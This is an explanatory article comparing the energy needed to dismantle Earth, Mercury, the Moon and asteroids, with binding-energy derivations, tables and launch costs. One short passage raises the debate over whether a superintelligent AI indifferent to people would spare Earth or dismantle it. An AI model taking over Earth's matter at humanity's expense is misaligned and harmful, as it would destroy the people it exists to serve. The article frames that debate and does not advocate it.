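# The energy cost of dismantling Earth compared with Mercury, the Moon and the asteroids

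## What it means to take a planet apart

Planetary disassembly means removing all or most of a planet's mass from the planet's own gravity. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calls this kind of study exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what a future industry could plausibly build, without predicting when or whether anyone would build it. The minimum energy needed to dismantle a planet can still be estimated quite closely, because it depends almost entirely on the planet's mass and radius, which astronomers have measured for every planet in the solar system.

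The usual motive for dismantling a planet is raw material. Earth contains far more rock and metal than Mercury, the Moon and the asteroids put together, but its gravity is much stronger, so a builder who wants matter in space has to choose between one large source and several smaller ones that are easier to lift from. *Ground to Dust* (2025), a paper on collisions in giant fleets of solar collectors, adds that planets disturb the collectors' orbits, so a builder might also want to clear them away. That motive is weak in the solar system, because most of its large planets already move on nearly circular orbits and keeping them there would be easier than removing them.

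### Energy, power and gravity wells

Lifting an apple one metre takes about one joule of energy. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A megajoule (MJ) is a million joules. Expressing the energy needed to dismantle a body in megajoules per kilogram (MJ/kg) lets us compare small bodies with large ones.

A gravity well is the region around a body from which matter can leave only if something supplies energy. Throw a ball upwards and it slows, stops and falls back. Throw it faster and it climbs higher, to where Earth's pull is weaker. At about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring the air, it never comes back, and that is Earth's escape speed. The escape energy is the same threshold, expressed as energy for each kilogram:

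escape energy = v²/2 = GM/R

Here v is the escape speed, G the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. For Earth, (11,200 m/s)²/2 is about 63 MJ/kg. For one kilogram, that is the energy a 2,000-watt electric kettle uses in just under nine hours, which is modest, but Earth's mass is 6 × 10²⁴ kg.

A planet's gravitational binding energy is the least energy needed to move all of its matter infinitely far apart against its own gravity. It is less than the planet's mass times the energy needed to lift one kilogram from the surface to infinity, because the remaining planet's pull weakens as matter is removed. If Earth were removed in thin shells, outermost first, the first shell would have to escape the pull of the whole planet, while the last few would have almost no mass left to escape from. For a planet of uniform density, the average kilogram takes three fifths as much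 energy to remove as the first, and the total is 3GM²/5R. Scientific American's *How Much Energy Would It Take to Blow Earth to Smithereens?* applies this formula to Earth and gets about 2 × 10³² joules. Earth's dense core raises the actual figure to about 2.5 × 10³² joules.

Dismantling Earth would take about 2 × 10³² joules. Humanity uses energy at a rate of roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, and at that rate would need more than 300 billion years to supply that much. The Sun, at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, radiates the same amount in about six days. The task therefore looks hopeless or almost trivial depending on how much of the Sun's light the builder already controls, and every builder starts out controlling little of it.

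Binding energy is the minimum energy needed to take a planet apart. Any real method would use more, because machines waste energy. Binding energy also doesn't include the energy needed to escape the Sun, whose gravity still holds material that has left the planet.

### Three ways of taking Earth's matter

Talk of an industry "using up the Earth" can mean three different things, and their energy costs are nowhere near each other.

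Using Earth's surface matter on Earth takes the least energy. Machines dig up rock, refine it and turn it into more machines, buildings or computers, and nothing leaves Earth's gravity well. Hauling a kilogram out of a mine one kilometre deep takes about 0.01 MJ (9.8 m/s² × 1,000 m), less than 1/6,000 of the energy needed to lift it off the planet. Chemical processing takes far more energy than hauling, with at least about 7 MJ needed to separate a kilogram of iron from its oxide. Nearly all human industry so far has used matter this way.

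Exporting part of the crust is different because every kilogram that leaves has to gain the full escape energy. The total energy required is the exported mass times 63 MJ/kg. For example, a layer one kilometre thick across the entire surface has a mass of about 1.4 × 10²¹ kg, given an area of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² and a rock density of 2,700 kg/m³. Lifting it would take about 9 × 10²⁸ joules, which is less than a two-thousandth of Earth's binding energy. The Sun radiates that much in under four minutes.

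Only disassembly, the removal of all or most of the planet, costs anything like the binding energy itself.

The 2 × 10³² joules needed to dismantle Earth would protect the mantle and core for a while, but they would not protect the surface, where people live, or ensure that Earth was mined last. The one-kilometre layer in the example is about one part in 4,300 of Earth's mass, and removing it would destroy every city, farm and forest. A builder who covered the land with factories and never launched anything would spend none of the binding energy and might still leave the planet uninhabitable. Here, "surface mining" covers both of the operations that need less energy, whether the matter stays on Earth or leaves, and "disassembly" means only taking the whole planet apart.

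### Dyson's proposal

The modern discussion began in June 1960 with *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, in which the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that astronomers listening for alien radio signals should also look for objects that glow in the infrared. He reasoned that any civilisation they found would probably be millions of years old and would have expanded until it ran short of matter or energy. For a civilisation in a system like ours, he set the limits at the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10²⁷ kg, and the whole output of the Sun.

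Dyson expected readers to find this absurd, so he offered some arithmetic. Growth of 1 percent a year multiplies an industry by 10¹² in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need about 10³⁷ joules, or 800 years of the Sun's total output. Spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would come to two tonnes per square metre, a layer two or three metres thick. That would be enough for a comfortable habitat with all its machinery. From outside, the sphere would be a dark object about the size of Earth's orbit, at 200 to 300 kelvin, radiating as much power as the star inside it but at wavelengths around 10 micrometres. Dyson said he was describing what may have happened in other systems, not predicting this for our own.

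The growth rate is the least certain of these inputs, since no physical law requires an industry to keep growing for 3,000 years. Growth could also be faster. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) argue in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3 percent a year to 15. Growing by Dyson's factor of 10¹² takes ln(10¹²)/ln(1 + r) years, where r is the yearly growth rate. This is about 930 years at 3 percent and 200 years at 15 percent.

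Many readers of Dyson's proposal pictured a solid shell around the star. Such a shell would be under enormous stress, and because the star would exert no net pull on it, any small push would set it drifting until it hit the star. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) recounts that Dyson answered his first critics in the journal *Science* by explaining that he meant a swarm of collectors. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, he regretted having written "artificial biosphere", a phrase that science fiction writers had turned into a rigid object named after him.

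A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together catch much of its light. Earth catches less than one part in two billion. Each collector follows its own orbit and bears almost no load, so it can be little more than a thin mirror that focuses sunlight on an engine or a solar cell. The swarm starts delivering power with the first collector, before the rest are built.

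Collectors need far less matter than habitats do. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), a paper on searching lunar soil for alien dust, compares the Jupiter's mass of material in Dyson's proposal with the lightest swarm that could stay in orbit at Earth's distance from the Sun without sunlight blowing it away. That swarm would have a mass of about 2 × 10²⁰ kg, one ten-millionth of Jupiter's. Whether a project requires dismantling a planet depends on where its mass falls in that range.

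In a later paper, from 1966, Dyson worked out how one might dismantle a planet by spinning it until it came apart. Freitas (1979) describes the scheme in *Xenology*. Conducting cables run around the planet along its lines of latitude and create a magnetic field. A stream of orbiting generators pushes against that field, each giving up some momentum to turn the planet faster. When Earth turns once in about 100 minutes, the rock at the equator is ready to fly off. Freitas gives the energy for reaching that point as about 4 × 10³⁰ joules, which looks ten times too low. The rotational energy of a solid body is ½Iω², and with Earth's moment of inertia I of 8.0 × 10³⁷ kg m² and one turn in 6,000 seconds, it comes to 4.4 × 10³¹ joules. Either figure covers only the energy needed to reach that speed, and the rest of the binding energy must still be supplied as the planet sheds its layers.

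### Mercury and machines that build machines

Most later writers chose Mercury over Jupiter. Mercury is small, rocky and close to the Sun. In an early mailing-list post in *SPACE*, Robert Bradbury (1999) imagined a growing array of collectors beaming power to Mercury to run mass drivers, electromagnetic tracks that accelerate cargo to launch speed without rocket fuel. He thought machinery built atom by atom could dismantle the planet in 11 days if it copied itself fast enough, and cheerfully admitted to making outrageous claims. He also advised, more soberly, launching only the materials that the builder absolutely needs in space.

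Armstrong and Sandberg, who credit Bradbury, developed the idea into a calculation in which disassembly takes decades. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) says a good source planet has low surface gravity, which reduces the energy needed for launches, and rock that contains the right materials for collectors. Mercury remains a common choice, and *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) uses it as the source for a swarm that would remove gas from the Sun. In his talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong called planetary disassembly the conservative assumption and said the daring one was that better materials would make it unnecessary.

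All these plans rely on a self-expanding industry, which makes more of its own machines from local material and so grows faster as it gets bigger. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double in size, and the seed is the first package of machinery sent to a new site. A 1980 NASA summer study sketched a 100-tonne lunar factory that could copy itself. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013), in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, estimated that 12 tonnes landed on the Moon over about 20 years might be enough if the seed did not have to copy itself at first. Under remote control from Earth, the seed would build machines cruder than itself, and the industry would then advance through something like the last three centuries of industrial history. Earth would supply the computer chips at first, but within a few decades of exponential growth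 even the chips would be too expensive to launch, so the lunar industry would have to make its own.

Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, estimates that a first factory would need about 50 doublings to grow to 10¹⁹ tonnes of structure and machinery running on nearly 1 percent of the Sun's output. Fifty doublings multiply a mass by about 10¹⁵, so the first factory would weigh roughly 10,000 tonnes. The expansion would take 50 years at one doubling a year, or a little over four at one a month. Starting with twice the mass saves only one doubling, so the doubling time matters much more than the size of the first shipment, but nobody has measured it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that capable robots costing $100,000 each could earn enough to double their number in about six months, but that calculation is for an economy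 on Earth, with suppliers and repair shops close by.

No such industry exists in space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that no system can yet copy or repair itself away from Earth without regular supplies, and estimates that this will become possible in 50 to 200 years, which it calls a guess. Companies have begun to talk about the first steps. In *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, Kovac (2026) reports on what Musk told investors about these plans in SpaceX's first months on the stock market.

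### From Mercury back to Earth

The recent argument is about whether a very capable AI, indifferent to people, would leave Earth alone if it ran an industry that could dismantle planets. Some enthusiasts for faster AI development think it would, because the solar system is so big. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI.

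Binding energies alone cannot settle that dispute. They give the energy needed to remove each kilogram from a body, but material for use on Earth never has to leave it, so the place of use matters as much as the depth of the gravity well. The order in which Earth, Mercury, the Moon and the asteroids would be dismantled also depends on how quickly the industry could double and from what starting point, how fast a planet could shed the waste heat from being dismantled, and whether the project needs 2 × 10²⁰ kg or 2 × 10²⁷ kg. The same factors determine whether Earth would be dismantled at all.

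## The gravitational cost of each body

Newton proved that a spherical planet pulls on anything outside it exactly as if all its mass were at its centre, which makes the energy needed to dismantle the planet easy to calculate. Lifting one kilogram to infinity from the surface of a ball of mass m and radius r takes Gm/r joules, regardless of the interior, as long as each layer has the same density all the way round.

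### Removing a sphere shell by shell

Take a ball of uniform density ρ, in kilograms per cubic metre, and peel it from the outside in. When the peeling has reached radius r, the ball that remains has mass

m = (4/3)πρr³

The next layer, of thickness dr, has mass

dm = 4πr²ρ dr

Each kilogram of that layer takes Gm/r joules to lift, so the whole layer takes

dU = (Gm/r) dm = (16/3)π²Gρ²r⁴ dr

Adding up the layers from the centre to the full radius R turns r⁴ into R⁵/5:

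U = (16/15)π²Gρ²R⁵

The density is the planet's mass M divided by its volume, (4/3)πR³. Putting that in for ρ gives the usual form, U = 3GM²/5R.

In *Gravitational Potential Energy of the Earth*, a study for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Rubincam (1977) modelled the same process in reverse, building the planet from shells brought in from infinity. He pointed out that each layer also attracts itself. The sum above can ignore this self-attraction because it shrinks with the square of the layer's thickness and vanishes as the layers get thinner.

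Energy used to lift matter against gravity is released when the matter falls back, so the total needed to dismantle a planet depends only on where the matter starts and where it ends. Removing the planet shell by shell, quarrying one hemisphere first, or splitting it in two and working on the halves would all take the same 3GM²/5R.

For Earth, GM is 3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s², M is 5.972 × 10²⁴ kg and R is 6.371 × 10⁶ m. The formula gives 2.24 × 10³² joules, or an average of 37.5 MJ per kilogram.

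### What the dense core adds

Earth's iron core holds about a third of the planet's mass in about a sixth of its volume. Dismantling Earth therefore takes more energy than dismantling a uniform sphere of the same mass and radius, because more of the matter starts deep in the gravity well.

The peeling shows where the extra energy goes. Suppose the builder has removed the crust and mantle, leaving a core of 1.90 × 10²⁴ kg with a radius of 3,485 km. The next kilogram takes Gm/r, or 36 MJ. In a uniform Earth, the same remaining mass would fill a ball 4,350 km in radius, and the next kilogram would take only 29 MJ. (A real core would swell a little once the weight above it had gone, which this comparison ignores.)

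Rubincam compared the gravitational binding energy of a uniform Earth, 2.24 × 10³² joules, with that of an Earth with a uniform core inside a uniform mantle, 2.45 × 10³² joules. The difference, 2.1 × 10³¹ joules, is the heat that a uniform Earth would have released as its iron sank to the middle, and anyone dismantling the planet has to supply that energy too.

A two-layer model is still a simplification. Geophysicists get a finer density profile from the speeds of earthquake waves at different depths. The most widely used profile is the Preliminary Reference Earth Model of 1981. In *Estimation of the Potential Gravitational Energy of the Earth*, Marchenko and Zayats (2008) used its 13 shells to calculate a total of 2.4884 × 10³² joules, or an average of 41.7 MJ per kilogram, which is 11 percent more than the uniform figure.

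The energy needed to disperse Earth has two parts. The first is the energy it would take if all of Earth's mass lay in a hollow shell at the surface. This is GM²/2R, or 1.87 × 10³² joules, and depends only on the planet's total mass and radius. The second part increases as mass is concentrated towards the centre, from 0.37 × 10³² joules for a uniform planet to 0.62 × 10³² joules for the real Earth.

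The estimate for Earth depends little on the assumed density profile. Marchenko and Zayats tried four smooth density curves and several two-layer models, and every one with a centre denser than the surface gave a value within about 2 percent of 2.49 × 10³² joules. Earth's flattening at the poles changes the result by about 5 × 10²⁷ joules, which is negligible. Its spin holds about 2.1 × 10²⁹ joules (½Iω², with I = 8.0 × 10³⁷ kg m² and one turn a day), which a builder might use, but this is less than a thousandth of the total.

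### Five bodies compared

The table compares Earth with four smaller bodies. Ceres is the largest object in the asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter. Escape energy, GM/R, is the energy needed to remove the first kilogram, and the last column is the binding energy divided by the mass. Earth's binding energy is Marchenko and Zayats's figure for a layered Earth, and the others are calculated from 3GM²/5R.

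| Body | Mass (kg) | Radius (km) | Escape energy | Binding energy (J) | Average per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, layered | 5.97 × 10²⁴ | 6,371 | 62.6 MJ/kg | 2.49 × 10³² | 41.7 MJ/kg |
| Earth, if uniform | 5.97 × 10²⁴ | 6,371 | 62.6 MJ/kg | 2.24 × 10³² | 37.5 MJ/kg |
| Mercury | 3.30 × 10²³ | 2,440 | 9.03 MJ/kg | 1.79 × 10³⁰ | 5.42 MJ/kg |
| Moon | 7.35 × 10²² | 1,737 | 2.82 MJ/kg | 1.24 × 10²⁹ | 1.69 MJ/kg |
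| Ceres | 9.38 × 10²⁰ | 470 | 0.133 MJ/kg | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.080 MJ/kg |
| Rock of 1 km radius | 8.4 × 10¹² | 1 | 0.56 J/kg | 2.8 × 10¹² | 0.34 J/kg |

The inputs for Earth and Mercury come from Aye's *Planetary Fact Sheets* (2025), an archive of NASA's tables. The tables also list escape speeds, so the energy per kilogram can be checked using v²/2. Earth's 11.186 km/s gives the expected 62.6 MJ/kg. Mercury's 4.3 km/s gives 9.2 MJ/kg, which is slightly too high because the table rounds the speed. Mercury's mass and radius imply 4.25 km/s, which gives 9.03 MJ/kg.

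*Planetary Satellite Physical Parameters*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists a measured GM of 4,902.8 km³/s² and a mean radius of 1,737.4 km for the Moon. Dividing GM by the radius gives 2.82 km²/s², which equals 2.82 MJ/kg. Ceres is slightly flattened, with diameters of 964.4, 964.2 and 891.8 km according to the Planetary Science Institute's *1 Ceres Information Page*, part of NASA's planetary data archive. A sphere of the same volume has a radius of 470 km.

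The rock is only an example, so the table assumes a density of 2,000 kg/m³. This is between JPL's figures for the two small moons of Mars (1,872 for Phobos and 1,471 for Deimos) and the density of solid rock, which is nearer 2,700. Any density below about 3,600 kg/m³ keeps the escape energy under one joule per kilogram. The escape speed is about one metre per second, so a person who left the surface at walking pace would not fall back.

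Gravity adds very little to the energy needed to dismantle a rock that size. A one-gigawatt power station could supply the rock's entire gravitational binding energy in about 47 minutes, and separating a kilogram of iron from its oxide takes millions of times more energy than lifting that kilogram off the rock.

### Why size matters so much

At a fixed density, mass grows as the cube of the radius. The escape energy, GM/R, therefore grows as R³/R, which is R²:

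escape energy = (4/3)πGρR²

For bodies of equal density, mass grows as R³ and the escape energy per kilogram grows as R². Binding energy is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows as R⁵, which matches the shell-by-shell sum. A planet with twice the radius of another has eight times the mass, and each kilogram takes four times as much energy to remove, so dismantling it takes 32 times as much energy.

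Earth and Mercury have similar average densities, 5,513 and 5,429 kg/m³, so the gravitational energy needed to dismantle them differs mainly because of their radii. Earth's radius is 2.61 times Mercury's. Squaring that ratio gives 6.8, close to the 6.9 that the full formula gives for energy per kilogram. Raising it to the fifth power gives 121, close to the 125 for total energy. Earth's slightly higher density accounts for both differences.

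By the same rule, a given mass takes less energy to dismantle if it is already in small pieces. If a planet's worth of rock were divided into 1,000 equal, well-separated balls, each would have a tenth of the planet's radius and a hundred-thousandth of its binding energy. Together, the balls would have a hundredth of the planet's binding energy. Asteroids therefore have a gravitational advantage, though the asteroid belt has far less mass than Mercury.

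### Which ratio answers which question

Writers often put Earth's binding energy at about 138 times Mercury's. That ratio comes from dividing Earth's 2.49 × 10³² joules by the 1.80 × 10³⁰ joules given for Mercury in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman's blog post on Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. The table's slightly lower figure for Mercury gives a ratio of 139.

The ratio of about 139 compares a layered Earth with a uniform Mercury. Treating both planets as uniform gives 125. Mercury also has a large iron core, so its binding energy must be above the uniform figure. EclipseWise's *Mercury Fact Sheet* lists moments of inertia, which measure how far a body's mass lies from its axis, as 0.33 for Mercury and 0.3308 for Earth, in units of MR². A uniform ball would have 0.4. If Mercury's core raises its binding energy by 11 percent, as Earth's does, dismantling Mercury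 takes about 2.0 × 10³⁰ joules and the ratio falls to about 125. Mercury's interior is less well known than Earth's, so the ratio is probably between 125 and 139.

Most of that ratio comes from Earth's size. Earth has 18 times Mercury's mass, and removing a kilogram from its surface takes 6.9 times as much energy, which multiplies to a factor of 125. Averaged over the whole planet, the energy per kilogram is also 6.9 times as high if both planets are treated as uniform, or 7.7 times as high if the calculation includes Earth's dense core but still treats Mercury as uniform.

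Dismantling all of Earth takes 138 times as much energy as dismantling all of Mercury, but this ratio doesn't show which planet is the better source of material. For a builder who needs a particular mass, the relevant measure is energy per kilogram, which is about seven times higher for Earth. Using 138 instead overstates the difference about twentyfold.

The lightest possible Dyson swarm would have a mass of about 2 × 10²⁰ kg. Lifting that much material from Earth takes 1.3 × 10²⁸ joules, compared with 1.8 × 10²⁷ from Mercury and 5.6 × 10²⁶ from the Moon. Lifting it from Ceres would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ joules but use up a fifth of Ceres.

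Per-kilogram figures assume that the source has enough material. Mercury's total mass is less than 10²⁴ kg, so for a project that needs that much, the comparison has to include Venus, Earth or the giant planets.

### Taking only part of a planet

Suppose a builder removes a fraction α of a uniform planet's mass, working from the outside in. The ball left behind has a fraction 1 − α of the original mass, and since its density hasn't changed, its radius has shrunk to R(1 − α)^(1/3). Binding energy goes as the fifth power of radius, so the remaining ball still holds U(1 − α)^(5/3). The energy spent so far is the difference:

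energy for a fraction α = U × [1 − (1 − α)^(5/3)]

For small α this is close to (5/3)αU. thequantummilkman uses the formula to argue for lighter collectors, since removing only a small fraction of Mercury's mass for a swarm takes very little of the planet's total binding energy.

The first kilograms removed from a planet take the most energy. For a uniform planet, the first tenth of the mass takes 16 percent of the total energy, the first half takes 68 percent, and the last tenth takes about 2 percent. Exporting a small amount of material from Earth therefore takes 62.6 MJ/kg, well above the average of 41.7 MJ/kg for dismantling the whole planet.

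The real Earth behaves in much the same way. Removing a layer reduces the pull of what remains but also brings the new surface closer to the centre, where the pull is stronger. The first effect is larger whenever the layer is more than a third as dense as the average of everything below it. Crustal rock, at about 2,700 kg/m³, is well above its threshold of 1,840, and the bottom of the mantle, at about 5,600, is well above its threshold of 3,600. Seawater is below the threshold, so removing the oceans would make the rock beneath harder to lift, by about one part in 5,000.

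Earth's crust, which includes all the land and the sea floor, has a mass of 2.5 × 10²² kg according to an appendix to a Macmillan textbook, so α is 0.0042. The formula gives the energy needed to remove it as 0.70 percent of the uniform total of 2.24 × 10³² joules, or 1.56 × 10³⁰ joules. The formula assumes a uniform planet, so applying it to the layered total would count the core's weight twice. Multiplying the crust's mass by 62.6 MJ/kg gives the same answer because the crust is so thin.

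Marchenko and Zayats provide an independent check. They assign 9.3 × 10²⁹ joules to the two crustal layers of the reference model, but this includes only half of the energy that binds the crust to the planet below, because their method splits the energy between any two pieces of matter equally. Removing the crust first requires both halves, or about 1.9 × 10³⁰ joules. This is higher than 1.56 × 10³⁰ joules mainly because the model spreads an average crust about 21 km thick over the whole globe, which gives the crust more mass than the textbook figure. Published estimates of the crust's mass differ by about 10 percent, according to *Earth Data*.

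Removing Earth's crust would therefore take about as much energy as dismantling all of Mercury (1.79 × 10³⁰ joules by the same uniform-density formula), but Mercury would yield 13 times as much matter. A builder who needed the material in space and could reach Mercury would have a strong energy reason to start there.

### How long the Sun would take

Joules on this scale mean little until they become times. Dividing each binding energy by the Sun's output, 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts to three figures, gives the shortest time in which the whole of that output could pay for the job:

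- Earth: 2.49 × 10³² J ÷ 3.83 × 10²⁶ W = about 7.5 days
- Earth's crust alone: about 68 minutes
- Mercury: 1.79 × 10³⁰ J ÷ 3.83 × 10²⁶ W = about 78 minutes
- The Moon: about 5.4 minutes
- Ceres: about a fifth of a second

Only a builder who already had a complete Dyson swarm could work at this rate. At the other extreme, a builder would have only the sunlight that falls on the planet. A planet catches as much light as a flat disc of the same radius, so the available power is the sunlight per square metre times πR².

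Earth receives 1,361 watts of sunlight per square metre and intercepts 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts in all. Mercury is much smaller but receives 9,083 watts per square metre, so it intercepts nearly as much, 1.70 × 10¹⁷ watts. ESA's *Meet Mercury* gives a range of 6,272 to 14,448 watts per square metre along the planet's elliptical orbit, but an average is adequate here because dismantling would take many thousands of orbits. Using all of that power, dismantling Earth would take about 45 million years and Mercury about 334,000. Almost all of the difference in time comes from Earth's greater binding energy.

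thequantummilkman puts the sunlight on Mercury at only 6.5 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is a slip. The post's own inputs, 9,159 watts per square metre and Mercury's cross-section, multiply to 1.7 × 10¹⁷. The error would stretch Mercury's 334,000 years to nearly nine million.

At a given density and distance from the Sun, a smaller body takes less time to catch sunlight equal to its binding energy. Binding energy grows as R⁵ and the sunlight caught grows only as R², so the time grows as R³. The Moon would take about 305,000 years, close to Mercury's time, because its weaker gravity makes up for weaker sunlight. Ceres receives only about 178 watts per square metre, yet would take about 19,000 years. The rock of 1 km radius, at the same distance from the Sun as Ceres, would catch about 560 megawatts and could match its binding energy in 84 minutes.

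Removing only part of a planet would take much less time. Lifting Earth's crust into space using the sunlight that Earth receives would take about 285,000 years. Lifting the 2 × 10²⁰ kg needed for the lightest swarm off Mercury would take about 340 years using the sunlight that Mercury receives, even if the collectors already launched sent no power back.

All these times are minimums, because they assume perfect machinery. They leave out digging, refining and launch losses. They also leave out the heat that the planet would have to shed, which can slow the work far more than a shortage of power.

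*Planetary Resource Extraction and Disassembly*, an article in the encyclopedia of the shared science-fiction setting Orion's Arm, estimates that dismantling Earth would take 22 days at the full output of a Sun-like star, assuming "relatively efficient" use of the light. Without losses, supplying the article's figure for Earth's binding energy, 2.18 × 10³² joules, would take 6.6 days. Its allowance for losses therefore more than triples the time, which implies an efficiency of about 30 percent. Its estimate of 563 years for Jupiter implies about the same efficiency, since 3GM²/5R gives Jupiter a binding energy of about 2.1 × 10³⁶ joules, or 171 years of the Sun's output. The article gives no engineering reason for that efficiency.

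Dismantling Mercury would take 78 minutes with the Sun's full output, but only if another body had already supplied the material for the collectors. A builder would normally want Mercury's matter to make the swarm of collectors, and so would not yet have that output.

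## Getting matter from the surface to where it is used

A kilogram that has just escaped from Mercury still orbits the Sun at Mercury's distance. Moving it anywhere else means working against the Sun's gravity, which can take much more energy than leaving the planet did.

### The Sun's gravity well

The energy of an object in a circular orbit around the Sun depends only on its distance a and the Sun's mass M:

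orbital energy per kilogram = −GM/2a

The minus sign means that the object is bound to the Sun and would need that much more energy to escape. With GM = 1.327 × 10²⁰ m³/s², the formula gives −1,146 MJ/kg at Mercury's average distance of 57.9 million km and −444 MJ/kg at Earth's 149.6 million km. The value is −164 MJ/kg at 2.7 times Earth's distance, near the middle of the asteroid belt.

The orbital energies of Mercury and Earth differ by 702 MJ/kg, 11 times the energy needed to escape Earth's gravity. The Do the Math blog post *Stranded Resources*, written by a physicist sceptical of space mining, plots the solar system as a single energy curve on which Earth's gravity well is a small dip in the side of the Sun's.

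A launcher on Mercury needs to supply much less than the full 702 MJ/kg, because Mercury is already moving fast around the Sun. If the launcher had to supply all of it, using Earth's own rock for anything built near Earth would take far less energy.

### Throwing cargo from a moving planet

Mercury circles the Sun at an average of 47.9 km/s. The standard low-energy route to Earth's orbit is a Hohmann transfer, half of an ellipse that touches Mercury's orbit at one end and Earth's at the other. Cargo has to start along it at 57.5 km/s. After climbing out of Mercury's gravity, it must therefore still be moving 9.61 km/s faster than the planet, in the same direction. The launcher supplies

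escape energy + v²/2 = 9.0 + 46.2 = about 55 MJ/kg

which means a launch speed of 10.5 km/s.

Measured relative to the Sun, the cargo gains 506 MJ/kg of kinetic energy as it speeds up from 47.9 to 57.5 km/s. Going from rest to 9.6 km/s would add only 46 MJ/kg, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. The other 460 MJ/kg comes from Mercury, which recoils from each launch and loses a little orbital energy.

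This works for a small export from Mercury. Launching 2 × 10²⁰ kg, enough for the lightest swarm, would slow the planet by about 6 metres per second. A builder who wanted to move most of Mercury outwards would eventually have too little planet left to push against, and would have to find the full 702 MJ/kg elsewhere or throw some of the matter towards the Sun.

The cargo reaches Earth's orbit after 105 days, moving at 22.3 km/s. An object in a circular orbit there moves at 29.8 km/s, so the cargo is 7.5 km/s too slow, and matching that speed takes another 28 MJ/kg. A rocket would burn propellant to supply it. A station could instead catch the cargo in a mass driver running as a generator and recover some of the energy. Bradbury hoped to use recovered launch energy to reshape the material or adjust its orbit. But each catch would slow the station, and something would have to push it back up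 to speed.

These figures are for circular orbits in one plane. Mercury's orbit is clearly elliptical, and launching when the planet is closest to the Sun cuts the launch energy from 55 to about 37 MJ/kg. But the kinetic energy from the speed difference on arrival rises from 28 to 44 MJ/kg, so the total hardly changes.

### The Moon and the asteroids

Cargo from the Moon has to escape both the Moon and Earth. At the Moon's distance, Earth's escape speed is 1.44 km/s, and the Moon already orbits at 1.02 km/s. The remaining 0.42 km/s adds 0.09 MJ/kg to the Moon's escape energy of 2.82 MJ/kg, for a total of 2.9 MJ/kg. The cargo then circles the Sun at Earth's distance and needs no large correction.

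An asteroid at 2.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun orbits at 18.1 km/s. To send cargo inwards, a launcher throws it against the asteroid's orbital motion at 4.8 km/s, which takes 11.5 MJ/kg. Escaping a small asteroid's gravity takes almost no energy, and even Ceres adds only 0.13 MJ/kg. Fifteen months later the cargo crosses Earth's orbit moving 6.2 km/s faster than Earth, which gives it 19.2 MJ/kg of kinetic energy relative to Earth. A catching station could use that extra speed. By momentum alone, about 1.2 kg arriving from the belt would offset each kilogram arriving from Mercury.

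Recoil is a bigger problem on an asteroid than on a planet. By the time a driver has launched half of a small asteroid at 4.8 km/s, it has added about 3.3 km/s to the speed of the remaining half and pushed it further from the Sun. The builder would need to throw some rock the other way to offset this.

The table gives the launch energy and then the energy of the speed gap on arrival, both in MJ/kg. "Near" a planet here means in the same orbit around the Sun but outside the planet's gravity well. The cargo's speed v along each transfer comes from v² = GM(2/r − 2/(r₁ + r₂)), where r is the cargo's distance from the Sun and r₁ and r₂ are the radii of the two orbits.

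| Source | Used near Mercury | Used near Earth | Used in the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 91.0 + 46.2 | 62.6 | 81.8 + 11.5 |
| Mercury | 9.0 | 55.2 + 28.4 | 128.3 + 40.9 |
| Moon | 24.9 + 46.2 | 2.9 | 17.1 + 11.5 |
| Small asteroid | 40.9 + 119.2 | 11.5 + 19.2 | almost 0 |

For use near Mercury, material from Mercury requires the least energy, by a factor of about eight. In the asteroid belt, asteroids require far less energy than the other sources. Near Earth, the Moon requires the least, at less than a tenth of the asteroid figure, and Mercury requires the most. Mercury's total of 84 MJ/kg is higher than the 63 MJ/kg needed to lift rock off Earth. Even a catching station that recovered all the arrival energy would only reduce Mercury's total to 55 MJ/kg, slightly below Earth's. Mercury's escape energy is a seventh of Earth's, but this advantage holds only if the builder uses the material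 close to the Sun.

The same speeds make it hard to deliver the first machines. A seed sent from Earth arrives 9.6 km/s faster than Mercury. Mercury's gravity raises that to 10.5 km/s at the surface, and there is no air to slow the seed down. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese probe launched in 2018, relied on nine planetary flybys and ion engines to match Mercury's speed. Because a seed is small, a builder could accept this difficulty once or twice.

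### Rockets carry their own propellant

A rocket pushes itself forward by throwing propellant backwards, and it must also accelerate the propellant it hasn't burned yet. The rocket equation gives the result:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(Δv/u)

Here Δv is the change in speed and u is the exhaust speed, which reaches about 4.5 km/s in the best hydrogen-oxygen engines. The table uses that value and leaves out the mass of the engines and tanks. The last column is the energy in the exhaust, ½u² for each kilogram burned.

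| Trip | Δv | Mass ratio | Energy per kilogram delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from Earth | 11.2 km/s | 12 | 111 MJ |
| Escape from Mercury | 4.25 km/s | 2.6 | 16 MJ |
| Escape from the Moon | 2.38 km/s | 1.7 | 7 MJ |
| Belt to Earth's orbit | 11.0 km/s | 11.5 | 107 MJ |
| Mercury to Earth's orbit | 18.0 km/s | 55 | 548 MJ |

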